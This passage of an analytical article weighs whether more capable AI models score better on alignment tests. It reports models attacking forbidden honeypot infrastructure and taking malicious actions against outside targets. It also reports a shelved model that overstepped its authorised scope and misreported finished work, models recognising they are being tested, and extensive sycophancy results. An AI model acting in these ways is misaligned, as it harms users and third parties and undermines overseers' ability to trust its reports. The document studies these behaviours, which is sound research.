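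Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, further complicates the comparison. Astra's reasoning showed it in 9.6% of the simulated tasks and Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed it, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is partly reassuring, but leaving out those tasks doesn't remove any where a model recognised the test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

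A smaller experiment better separates cheating from skill. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a "flag". OpenAI then planted a second flag in nearby infrastructure that a well-aligned model should leave alone. Getting the second flag took substantial work, but no more than some of the easier ExploitGym problems. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden infrastructure 55.4% of the time. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately 1.3% of the time.

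Greater skill at the assigned task can't explain much of that difference, because Astra failed at the task in nearly every run and still didn't cheat. Anthropic's impossible coding problems also limit how much task skill can affect the result. Capability could still have helped in another way. Astra often reasoned about whether the task was intentionally impossible, and a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would.

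Alignment training is a likely cause too. OpenAI penalised cheating and unauthorised actions across Astra's other training tasks, though it built no honeypots to target this test. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while working on difficult ExploitGym problems. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, and strengthened its alignment training among other safeguards. So Astra had both more capability and more safety training than Sol, as the forum critic would have expected. Here that overlap supports the developer's case, because the extra safety training is a plausible cause other than capability.

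The perfect score did not carry over to a related test. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. With a more explicit ban, it did so in 2 of 500. The institute could not tell how much Astra's actions depended on a belief that the targets were simulated. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, tested the model for three days and found that it often showed awareness of being evaluated. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

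The system card also includes a small comparison between models from the same family, as adamk recommended. OpenAI tested how often its models caused harm in simulated office work, for example by making unauthorised purchases or leaking data. The table below shows the rates when the models had no policy telling them when to ask for confirmation. As a stand-in for capability, it uses length-adjusted scores on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark.

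| Model | HealthBench Professional | Misaligned outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7 | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57.7 | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | 18.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 | 3.4% |

Within the GPT-5.6 family, the most capable model was hardly safer than the least capable, and the middle model was the safest. It therefore seems unlikely that capability alone lowered the rate to 3.4% in Astra. Three models and one medical benchmark are weak evidence, and office mishaps are not the same as reward hacking, but this evidence is still more informative than a comparison between Astra and Sol alone.

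### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it had shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went beyond the tasks that users had authorised, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. The original news report did not name them, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

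Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes the model as more capable at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before the work is complete. Jain said it was hard to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope against letting it push through obstacles. Training the model to persist may have made it more likely to overstep, though OpenAI had not yet established the cause. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that the company planned to keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and to use reinforcement learning that rewards the right behaviour. That suggests OpenAI thought later training could fix the problem.

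On these two tests, a more capable model got a lower safety score. The tests concerned deception and scope, and OpenAI has not said how the model did on sycophancy or reward hacking. But a false report of finished work resembles reward hacking, since the model gets approval for something it hasn't done.

The safetywashing argument doesn't apply to OpenAI's decision, because the company used the scores to diagnose a problem and claimed no progress. But the decision does affect what outsiders can learn from published scores. If developers hold back models that become more capable and less aligned, a study of released models will omit the strongest evidence against a positive correlation between capability and alignment. Capability will then look better for alignment than it is. It's impossible to estimate the size of this bias from one shelved model, particularly when developers don't have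 to announce the others.

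## Factual pushback, where knowledge and deference both affect the score

In a factual pushback test, a researcher asks a model a question that has a correct answer, as in the exchange about Australia's capital, and then objects to the reply or suggests a wrong answer. The flip rate is the share of answers that the model changes. In a common variant, the researcher puts the wrong suggestion in the same message as the question and compares the model's answer with the one it gives without a suggestion. Researchers who use this variant often report a follow rate, the share of answers that match the suggestion.

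A low rate may mean that a model stands by what it knows, or just that it knows a lot.

### How knowledge lowers the flip rate

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and then face an objection to every answer. Both flip on 10% of the answers they know and 50% of the answers they don't. Model A knows 60 answers, so it flips on 6 of those and 20 of the other 40, for a total of 26. Model B knows 90, so it flips on 9 of those and 5 of the other 10, for a total of 14. The two models are equally deferential, but B's flip rate is just over half of A's.

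In general,

flip rate = a·k + (1 − a)·u

where a is the share of answers the model knows, k is its flip rate on those, and u is its flip rate on the rest. Each extra percentage point of knowledge changes the flip rate by k − u points, which is −0.4 in this example. A developer could raise its model's accuracy by 10 points, leave its deference alone, and report a flip rate 4 points lower as progress on sycophancy.

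Real models do change their wrong answers more often than their right ones. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) tested three models in six languages, using 100 questions from each of two question sets. After each answer, they applied four kinds of pressure, such as telling the model that most people disagree. On TruthfulQA, GPT-5.4 mini changed 21% of its right answers and 64% of its wrong ones. Llama 3.1 8B changed 49% and 79%, respectively. Since Llama also got about half of the questions wrong, most of the answers it changed were wrong to begin with. The researchers call giving up a wrong answer "uninformed deference" and reserve "true sycophancy" for giving up a right one.

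Many of the flips from wrong answers did no harm. The objections didn't name an alternative, and 40–45% of these flips were to the correct answer.

### Counting only answers that were right at first

The usual correction is to ignore questions that the model got wrong before the pushback:

conditional flip rate = right answers that became wrong / answers that were right at first

In the example, this gives 6/60 for model A and 9/90 for model B, or 10% for both. But the correction works perfectly only because we are told which answers come from knowledge. A researcher sees only which answers are right, and some of those are lucky guesses.

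Suppose the questions are multiple choice with four options, and the models guess whenever they don't know. Model A gets 10 of its 40 guesses right, so it starts with 70 right answers. It gives up 6 answers it knew and 5 it guessed, for a conditional flip rate of 11/70, or 15.7%. Model B's rate is 11.1%. Conditioning removes most of the gap between them, but B still looks less sycophantic.

Confidence also matters when a model didn't simply guess its answer. If a question has two possible answers and the user is right 70% of the time, a model that was 55% sure of its answer should be only 34% sure after the user disagrees, so it ought to switch. A model that was 95% sure should still be 89% sure, so it ought to stay. Both models give the user's opinion the same weight and neither is flattering the user, but a test would record a flip for the first model if its original answer was right.

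Conditioning on right answers can also make the more capable model look worse, because that model gets more hard questions right. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) graded questions by how many of three reference models could answer them. On geography questions, the models in the study gave up 11% of their right answers at the easiest level and 43% at the hardest. Suppose two models are equally firm at each level, flipping on 10% of easy answers and 40% of hard ones. If one gets only 50 easy questions right, and the other gets those 50 and 30 hard ones right, their conditional flip rates are 10% and 21%. Comparing models only on questions that both got right avoids this problem, though it discards the hard questions that only the stronger model can answer.

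Scores can also be too close to the maximum to tell models apart, which is called a ceiling effect. In *PARROT*, Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni asked 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions, with and without a false claim from a supposed expert. GPT-5 switched to the expert's false answer on only 7 of the 1,201 questions it had answered correctly. A successor could score only slightly better, however much its alignment improved.

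### Why resistance alone is a bad target

A model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score on all of these measures, even though it ignores valid corrections too.

*PARROT* can't identify such a model, because its experts are always wrong. GPT-4o mini kept 91 wrong answers when given a different wrong suggestion, and GPT-5 kept 45. Çelebi and colleagues call these answers stubborn errors and warn against mistaking them for robustness.

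A fairer test also includes users who are right. When Seo and colleagues gave models the correct answer to questions the models had got wrong, the models accepted it 53% of the time on average. In most model families, larger models accepted it more often. They also resisted wrong suggestions better, so they were not simply more stubborn.

Some models resist pushback because they are too sceptical. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, asked models to judge whether causal claims were valid. Claude 3.5 Haiku did well at rejecting invalid claims, but it also rejected 60% of the valid ones in the simplest category. No user objected to the model's answers in this test, but the same habit would help a model score well on a test that used only wrong objections.

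In another paper, *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control*, Chang (2026) had a second model check GPT-5.1's answers to arithmetic problems and send back any that failed. The checker reduced GPT-5.1's adoption of wrong hints from 11.4% to zero, but it also reduced its acceptance of correct hints from 100% to 88%. Two-sided tests, which score resistance and acceptance together, would show both changes.

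### More accurate models usually give way less

The broadest evidence suggests that more accurate models are now less sycophantic about facts. Seo and colleagues asked 14 open-weight models 42,608 questions, phrasing the user's opinion in 21 ways. Across the models, accuracy and the conditional flip rate had a correlation of −0.73, or +0.73 if the flip rate is reversed so that higher means safer. With only 14 models, the 95% interval for the reversed figure runs from about +0.33 to +0.91. This is an ordinary correlation with accuracy on these questions rather than a rank correlation with general capability.

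Part of this correlation probably has nothing to do with deference. The researchers also measured how often a model abandoned a right answer after the user agreed with it. This isn't sycophancy, yet its correlation with accuracy was even stronger, at −0.80. Less accurate models evidently change their answers more readily whatever the user says. But the average rate was only about 4.5% when the user agreed, compared with 19.5% when the user suggested a wrong answer. This instability therefore can't account for most of the sycophancy the researchers measured, even if it helps explain which models did worst.

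Increasing model size also helped most between 1 billion and 10 billion parameters, and the trends flattened beyond that. Larger models were no better at correcting their own mistakes when the user suggested a wrong answer.

*PARROT* covers stronger models than these and publishes enough detail to compare the raw follow rate with a conditional one. The last column of this table gives the conditional rate, which is the share of initially right answers that each model replaced with the expert's wrong one.

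| Model | Accuracy without pressure | Follow rate | Right answers given up for the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 44.0% | 94.0% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4 | 72.1% | 80.3% | 74.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.1% | 18.4% | 6.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.4% | 10.8% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 10.2% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.2% | 3.6% | 0.6% |

GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 closely resemble the invented models A and B. They abandoned initially correct answers about equally often, even though GPT-4o mini looks much more sycophantic by follow rate. Much of the difference in follow rate comes from mistakes that GPT-4o mini would have made anyway. It had already chosen the expert's wrong option without any suggestion on 135 questions, compared with 44 for Sonnet. GPT-5's follow rate has the same flaw, since 35 of the 47 answers it counts were errors the model had already made unprompted.

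Across all 22 models, however, conditioning changes the capability correlation little. Using accuracy without pressure as a proxy for general capability, the correlation is +0.85 for the follow rate and +0.81 for the conditional rate. More capable models therefore do better on this test mainly for some reason other than having fewer wrong answers to abandon. *Safetywashing* (2024), which used older models and a different test, found a correlation of the opposite sign for sycophancy, −66.8%.

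Greater confidence could be one reason. Another could be better training, since most of the accurate models in *PARROT* are also newer. GPT-4o mini is less accurate than GPT-4 but followed the expert far less often, which knowledge can't explain. Çelebi and colleagues also compared a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model before and after its post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training left the model's size unchanged but raised its accuracy without pressure by 10.8 points and cut its follow rate by 27.3 points.

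An even stronger correlation comes from models that judge images, but it is less relevant to pushback. In *SycoPhantasy*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had six small vision-language models, with 450 million to 8 billion parameters, rate how well 173,810 portraits matched their written descriptions. They counted a rating as sycophantic if it was high but the model's explanation mentioned few of the described features. The rate of sycophantic ratings fell from 22.3% in the smallest model to 6.0% in one with 7 billion parameters, and its correlation with size was −0.96. No user expressed an opinion or objected to anything, and a small model could score badly just by writing thin explanations. A more direct measure in the paper, of the gap between ratings and evidence, correlated less strongly with size (−0.74), and that correlation was not statistically significant.

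### Why some results point the other way

A single model sometimes flips more often in languages where it is more accurate. In Pokharel and Agrawal's study, Qwen 2.5 7B was most accurate in English, where it got 70% of the TruthfulQA questions right but gave up 64% of those right answers under pressure. In Japanese, it got 60% right and gave up only 10% of them. For all three models and both question sets, languages with higher accuracy tended to have higher conditional flip rates (the share of right answers given up), with correlations between 0.62 and 0.83.

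Each of those correlations rests on only six languages. In Pokharel and Agrawal's more careful analysis, five of the six estimates still pointed the same way, but only one was statistically distinguishable from no effect. The most accurate of the three models, GPT-5.4 mini, was also the least sycophantic overall, which is compatible with the correlations across languages within each model. A model may know more in English and also have had more training to please users in English, so its knowledge and sycophancy rise together across languages. A developer that trains its whole model better can still lower the flip rate in every language.

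The choice of denominator explains another apparent exception. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six models whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine or fabricated, then told them they were wrong. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, gave up a right answer in 18.0% of all trials, compared with 13.0% for the less accurate GPT-4.1. But o3 initially got 73.5% of the reviews right, compared with 56.0% for GPT-4.1, so it had more right answers to give up. Dividing by those figures gives conditional flip rates of about 24.5% for o3 and 23.2% for GPT-4.1, which are practically the same.

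Jittham instead suggests a ceiling effect, since GPT-4.1 called 92.5% of the reviews genuine at first and had little room to call more of them genuine. But the user always argued for the opposite of the model's answer, and GPT-4.1 could have switched from "genuine" to "fabricated" as easily as any other model.

Neither comparison is very reliable. Random guessing would get half of the reviews right, so many of GPT-4.1's right answers may have been guesses, and conditioning can't identify which ones. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. According to its flip counts, o3 lost a right answer in 18.0% of trials and gained one in 6.5%, which should have lowered its accuracy by 11.5 points, but the paper reports a fall of 7.0 points.

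The hardest case to explain away comes from arithmetic. In *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control*, Chang took the 100 GSM8K problems with the longest solutions and added a message in which the user gave a wrong answer and claimed to have calculated it. GPT-5.1 solved 76% of the problems and gave the user's wrong number on 8. GPT-3.5 solved only 43% but never gave the user's number. Its true rate could be as high as about 3%, but the difference in how often the two models gave the user's number is unlikely to be due to chance.

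On 500 easier problems, the order reversed. When a second model checked the answers, which allows the closest comparison, GPT-3.5 adopted 24–32% of the wrong hints, depending on the checker, and GPT-5.1 adopted less than 0.5%. With the same kind of checking on the hard problems, GPT-3.5 adopted none and GPT-5.1 adopted 3–4%.

Chang's explanation is that sycophancy takes ability, because a model has to build a plausible argument for a wrong hint in order to adopt it. GPT-3.5 could do this only for easy problems, while GPT-5.1 could also do it for hard ones.

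That would be a way for capability to make sycophancy worse, but GPT-5.1's written reasoning doesn't support it. When asked to count the integers whose square is less than 50, GPT-5.1 correctly counted 15, wrote that the user's hint of 7 was wrong, and then answered 7. Chang reports the same pattern in all eight failures. Because the model rejected the hint instead of rationalising it, the error must have occurred between the reasoning and the final answer, or possibly in the program that extracted the answer from the text.

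The answer format is a simpler explanation for part of GPT-3.5's perfect score. In a four-option test, a model that picks a wrong option at random will match the user's wrong suggestion a third of the time. When the answer can be any number, a model that gets the problem wrong will almost never give the user's number by chance. GPT-3.5 got 57 of the hard problems wrong, and all 57 errors counted as resistance. A model's lack of knowledge therefore raises its follow rate on multiple-choice questions and can lower it on open-ended ones.

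Question difficulty also affects the score, but not always in the weaker model's favour. Çelebi and colleagues gave three models 100 open-ended questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test. GPT-5's follow rate was 14%, compared with about 4% on the multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4.1's was 27%, compared with 10%. The harder questions made both models more deferential, but the order of the three didn't change, and GPT-4 still did far worse, at 63%. In Chang's experiments, difficulty had no consistent effect on GPT-5.1. With no checker and the same instructions, it adopted more wrong hints on the easier problems (11.4%) than on the hard ones (8.0%).

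Capability may sometimes help a model reason its way into accepting a user's mistake, but these experiments don't establish that. The results conflict mostly because researchers counted different things and asked questions of different difficulty. When researchers compare models on initially correct answers, the more accurate models are usually better at keeping those answers under pushback.

### Small changes in wording can reorder models

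Even a well-chosen measure can give misleading results if the user's messages differ in ways the researchers didn't intend. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found two such problems in SycEval, the factual test in which Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model.

SycEval compares objections made after the model's answer with objections made before it. On mathematics questions, it reported more sycophancy when the objection came first (61.75% against 56.52%) and attributed the difference to timing. But an objection made before the model answers has to name the answer it favours, so all of SycEval's early objections did. The two mildest of its four kinds of late objection only told the model it was wrong, so the comparison varied both the timing of the objection and whether it named an answer.

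Gupta and colleagues added the missing comparison, a late objection that names an answer. Naming an answer raised the follow rate by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points, depending on the model and the test. When both kinds of objection named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of five comparisons, and models gave way less when the objection came first.

Naming an answer can also help the model. On questions that Qwen 2.5 3B had got wrong, having the user name the right answer raised the rate of successful corrections from 12.1% to 77.8%. On questions it had got right, having the user name a wrong answer raised the rate of harmful flips from 18.5% to 43.5%. A combined rate counts both as the same behaviour and depends on how many questions of each kind the test contains. Gupta and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the two directions separately.

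The other problem is that the placement of a format instruction can change the score. Automatic graders need answers in a fixed format, so a test might tell the model to reply with a single letter. SycEval puts its format instruction in the user's objection. Gupta and colleagues compared putting a similar instruction there with putting it in the original question, using 36 multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered correctly. Moving it into the question made Qwen 2.5 3B give way 19.0 points more often and Qwen3 4B 7.8 points less often. The two instructions were worded slightly differently, but it is hard to attribute the opposite effects to that, since both models saw the same versions.

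They then moved SycEval's instruction within its open-ended test without changing the wording. Llama 3.1 8B gave way 5.1 percentage points less often, while Qwen3 4B hardly changed. Nearly all of Llama's improvement was in harmful flips, which fell from 54.7% to 42.8%.

These models all have at most 8 billion parameters, and the larger models that developers now release may be less sensitive to such details. But Seo and colleagues found that nearly every model they tested, including some with far more than 8 billion parameters, reacted strongly when the user wrote "we think" instead of "I think". When that phrasing introduced a wrong suggestion, average accuracy fell by 29 points, to 28%. If a phrase affects some models more than others, the choice of phrase can change their ranking and therefore the correlation with capability.

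## Agreement and flattery where there is no correct answer

A chatbot that knows Australia's capital can use that fact to correct a user who insists it is Sydney. It has no such fact to rely on when a user asks whether governments should be smaller, or whether she was wrong to skip her sister's wedding, so knowing more doesn't directly help a model resist agreeing with the user on these questions.

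Capability may still affect the score indirectly. A more capable model is better at working out what a user would like to hear, which could make it more sycophantic, but it may also have more settled judgements and so could be harder to sway. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and measured how far a user's opinion shifted their verdicts on short scenarios. Across ten of the models, the effect of a fairly confident opinion was on average 39.7 percentage points larger where a model's own repeated verdicts had been split than where they had been consistent. Opus 5 did not shift in either case.

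### Questions with a biography attached

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) introduced the best-known test of agreement with users' opinions. Each item is a short biography of a user that reveals a viewpoint, followed by a question with two possible answers. The topics are politics, philosophy and research on language processing. In an invented example, a rancher from Wyoming complains about interference from Washington, then asks whether the model prefers (A) a bigger government or (B) a smaller one. The sycophantic answer is B, but it would be A if the user were a union organiser from Seattle who wanted more public services.

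The score is the share of answers that match the user's view. If the test includes equal numbers of users on each side, a model with fixed opinions matches half of them. A model that can't make sense of the biographies and picks letters at random also matches half. Suppose a model works out what the user wants to hear on a share r of the items, sides with the user on a share s of those, and matches half of the rest by chance:

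match rate = r·s + (1 − r)/2

Suppose two models both side with the user 90% of the time when they know the user's view, and match it half the time by chance when they don't. The weaker model can infer the view on only 20% of items, so its match rate is 58%. The stronger model can always infer it, so its match rate is 90%. The weaker model looks almost neutral, though it is just as deferential.

Inferring a user's view and deferring to it seem to be partly separate. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave 13 models either a user's stated opinion or only a description of the user's political type, from which a model would have to guess the opinion. How much stated opinions swayed a model did not reliably predict how much political types swayed it.

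Perez and colleagues found that larger models were more sycophantic. Klem and Peters (2026) report in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* that some models matched users' views more than 90% of the time. *Safetywashing* used Perez and colleagues' dataset two years after their study, so its correlation of −66.8% applies to agreement with users' views, not to agreement with their factual claims.

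### Has sycophancy improved with capability?

Newer models' results on the biography questions don't support the 2024 forecast that more capable models would eventually be less sycophantic. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) tested models on 900 of the questions in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. Llama 3.1 8B sided with the user on 96.3% of them, a DeepSeek-R1 model on 95.7% and Qwen3 8B on 93.6%. GPT-4o mini still did so on 89.0% under the best of eight system prompts. Fine-tuning Llama on data that included firm replies to sycophancy prompts lowered its rate only to 90.4%.

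These rates are so close to the maximum that they could hardly rise further. They also show that models with about 8 billion parameters can now reliably infer the user's view from the biographies, so an inability to do so no longer limits their sycophancy.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models at each stage of training. The table compares the original text predictor with the finished assistant on three kinds of sycophancy, and higher scores are worse.

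| Model | Giving up right answers | Biography questions | Personal advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% → 42.6% | 71.4% → 91.7% | 41.2% → 74.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% → 67.9% | 71.6% → 93.5% | 52.9% → 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% → 45.7% | 72.1% → 93.5% | 47.5% → 74.0% |

The same training made all three models less sycophantic about facts and more sycophantic about everything else. A developer could truthfully report either result.

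One possible reason is that developers can check factual answers against a key, while for opinions and advice they rely more on what people like. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 1,604 people, in which participants rated sycophantic advice about personal conflicts higher in quality and trusted the model more. The sycophantic advice also left them surer that they were in the right and less willing to make amends.

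But human preferences may not be the main cause. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak preference for more agreeable answers in three sets of human ratings. Yang and colleagues attribute most of the problem to earlier training, especially the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Their figures for OLMo 3 support this less clearly, since 13.9 points of its 21.9-point rise on the biography questions came after that stage.

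There appear to be no published scores on the biography questions for the strongest models of 2026, but other opinion tests cover some recent models. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) classified Claude Haiku 4.5 as sycophantic on 2 of 38 topics when the user asked for its view directly, and Mistral Large 3 on 30. Haiku is Anthropic's small, cheap model, yet it had the lowest rate in a study that also covered Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. When users argued for a position instead of asking a question, the rate rose sharply for nearly every model, including Llama 4 Maverick, which went from 13 topics to 36.

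Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide better evidence for the forecast. They sent 14 models messages whose claims often needed correction or qualification, on subjects ranging from facts to the user's self-image. The models agreed inappropriately at rates from 0.18% to 47.88%. Adding a profile that matched the user raised the rate in every model, but by only 0.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 21.4 points in the much weaker GPT-4o mini. In 2022, by contrast, larger models adapted more to a user's biography.

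Still, capable models vary a lot. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, a user's opinion shifted Claude Sonnet 5 by 17.5 points even on scenarios where its own verdict had been consistent, but did not shift Opus 5. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) plotted sycophancy in advice about decisions against models' release dates and found no improvement since 2024. Sycophancy rose slightly, but the rise was not statistically significant.

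The forecast has therefore held fairly well for facts, but not for opinions, which the 2024 test measured. A few leading models now resist users' opinions almost completely. But some equally recent models don't, and a small model can do better than larger ones, so how a developer trains its models probably matters more here than their general capability.

### Comparing chatbots with human advisers

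Much flattery doesn't involve a stated opinion at all. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, define social sycophancy as excessive protection of a user's self-image, and measure four forms of it:

- Validation is reassuring users that their feelings or views are justified.
- Indirectness is giving vague suggestions where clear guidance is possible.
- Framing is accepting a user's assumptions without questioning them.
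- Moral sycophancy is taking the user's side in a conflict, whichever side that is.

For the first three, another model judges whether each reply shows the behaviour. On requests for advice, the score is the model's rate minus the rate in human replies to the same requests, so zero means a model is as sycophantic as people. Models validated users in 72% of replies and humans in 22%. Some of that difference may be harmless kindness, so the researchers also used posts from a Reddit forum where readers had agreed that the poster was in the wrong. On those posts, models were still 46 percentage points more sycophantic than humans on average.

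The test for moral sycophancy needs no human baseline. The researchers took 1,591 posts in which readers had cleared the poster of blame, and had a model retell each story from the other person's side. A chatbot is morally sycophantic if it clears the narrator in both versions. This separates sycophancy from unusual moral views, because a model with odd but consistent views should still blame one of the two people.

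The table shows six of the 11 models. The first three columns give the difference from humans on general advice, in percentage points. The fourth shows how often a model accepted a questionable assumption, such as a user's belief that their partner doesn't care about them.

| Model | Validation | Indirectness | Framing | Accepted assumption | Cleared both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | +59 | +73 | +30 | 82% | 68% |
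| Llama 3.3 70B | +56 | +73 | +30 | 81% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | +56 | +78 | +34 | 84% | 40% |
| GPT-5 | +44 | +32 | +22 | 95% | 22% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +54 | +60 | +27 | 82% | 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | +52 | +35 | +16 | 78% | 15% |

The two Llama models have nearly identical scores, although one is almost nine times as large. Cheng and colleagues found no consistent effect of size in the Mistral models either. They note that in earlier work on factual questions, Llama 8B was twice as sycophantic as Llama 70B.

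GPT-5 shows the same split between facts and advice. OpenAI had made changes to reduce its sycophancy, and it abandoned only 0.6% of its correct answers in Çelebi and colleagues' factual test. Yet it accepted questionable assumptions more often than any of the other ten models. Its moral score is hard to interpret. A model that chose each verdict at random, with equal odds, would clear both sides 25% of the time, and a model that blamed everyone would get a perfect score of 0%.

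The problem persists in later models. Klem and Peters ran the Reddit tests on four models from 2026, both through the programming interfaces researchers normally use and through the companies' public chat products. The rates below are averaged over the four forms, with no human baseline subtracted.

| Model | Programming interface | Chat product |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
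| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

DeepSeek's model cleared both sides 82.3% of the time through the API but only 43.0% of the time in the chat product. The older DeepSeek-V3 did so 65% of the time in ELEPHANT, so whether DeepSeek has improved on this test depends on which version of the access is used, API or chat. General capability is unlikely to explain such a large gap within a single model.

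A model's own opinion can also serve as the baseline. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared how seven models judged a conflict independently with what they told a user who was involved in it. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model least likely to switch from blaming the user to clearing them, did so 27.7% of the time.

Real conversations contain less sycophancy than these tests might suggest. Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2026), found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships, the subject of many of the Reddit posts, and 38% in those about spirituality.

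### Tests that hardly agree

Syco-bench, a smaller benchmark, has four tests. They measure whether a model sides with the user over a friend in an argument, moves its position towards the user's, favours an idea more when told it is the user's, and plays along with delusional statements. Models differ substantially on each test, but the correlations between the tests are generally weak. Syco-bench suggests that the tests capture separate aspects of sycophancy, or that some of them don't measure it very well. In either case, a correlation between capability and scores on one test is little evidence of a similar correlation on the other three.

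In a five-day project in 2026, trainee researchers looked more directly for a link with capability. They scored 14 models from across the Epoch Capabilities Index on sycophancy, dishonesty and attempts to persuade users, with 26 rewordings of each question. Models that looked badly misaligned on one test could look fine on another. The researchers found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how much rewording changed its scores. The main exception was that presenting a question as hypothetical increased sycophancy more in less capable models, but a few weak Llama models accounted for most of that trend.

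The study used only three basic questions for sycophancy and two for each of the other tests, and many models scored close to 0 or 1. Floor and ceiling effects like these can hide a real correlation with capability.

### What "less sycophantic" can mean

Researchers who study sycophancy would not all accept the same evidence of improvement. The experts surveyed by Ye and colleagues mostly agreed that open flattery is sycophantic, but they were divided over softened criticism and a comforting tone. A developer that trains its model to be blunter will get a better indirectness score, but some of those experts would say the change had nothing to do with sycophancy.

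A developer can call a new model less sycophantic without qualification if it improves on some forms of sycophancy and gets worse on none. GPT-5 doesn't meet that standard. It did better than GPT-4o on average and on eight of ELEPHANT's 11 scores, but worse on the other three, which all concerned framing. GPT-5 is less likely than GPT-4o to tell both people in a quarrel that they did nothing wrong, but more likely to go along with a user's mistaken belief about their partner.

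## Reward hacking measured with hidden tests

Code is easier to check than personal advice because researchers can run it. The calendar function that recognises only its five test dates would fail on any other date. To catch programs like this, researchers hide some tests from the agent and calculate the hidden-test gap, which is the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden ones. For the calendar function, the gap is 100 percentage points. But a program written without cheating can also have a gap if it has bugs, and more capable models write fewer bugs, so a smaller gap can reflect greater capability.

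### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 30 tasks, with reference solutions ranging from about 1,500 lines of code for a JSON parser to about 110,000 for an operating system kernel. Each agent got a written specification and a set of visible tests, and revised its program over many rounds to pass more of them.

Each visible test covers a single feature, while the hidden tests combine features. For a SQL database, separate visible tests check that a query can select records, join two tables and group the results. A hidden test may combine all three in one query.

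Every model tested could pass nearly all the visible tests, but hidden pass rates varied widely. The gap between the two pass rates shrank as models' scores rose on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, though even the strongest models had one. The gap was larger on larger tasks. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the reference solution's length, although the fit was loose (R² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

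Ordinary programming mistakes would produce both patterns. Weaker programmers make more of them, and a large program has more places to make them.

### Why the gap tracks programming ability

If v is the visible pass rate and h is the hidden pass rate, then

gap = v − h

When every model passes nearly all the visible tests, v is close to 1 for all of them, so

gap ≈ 1 − h

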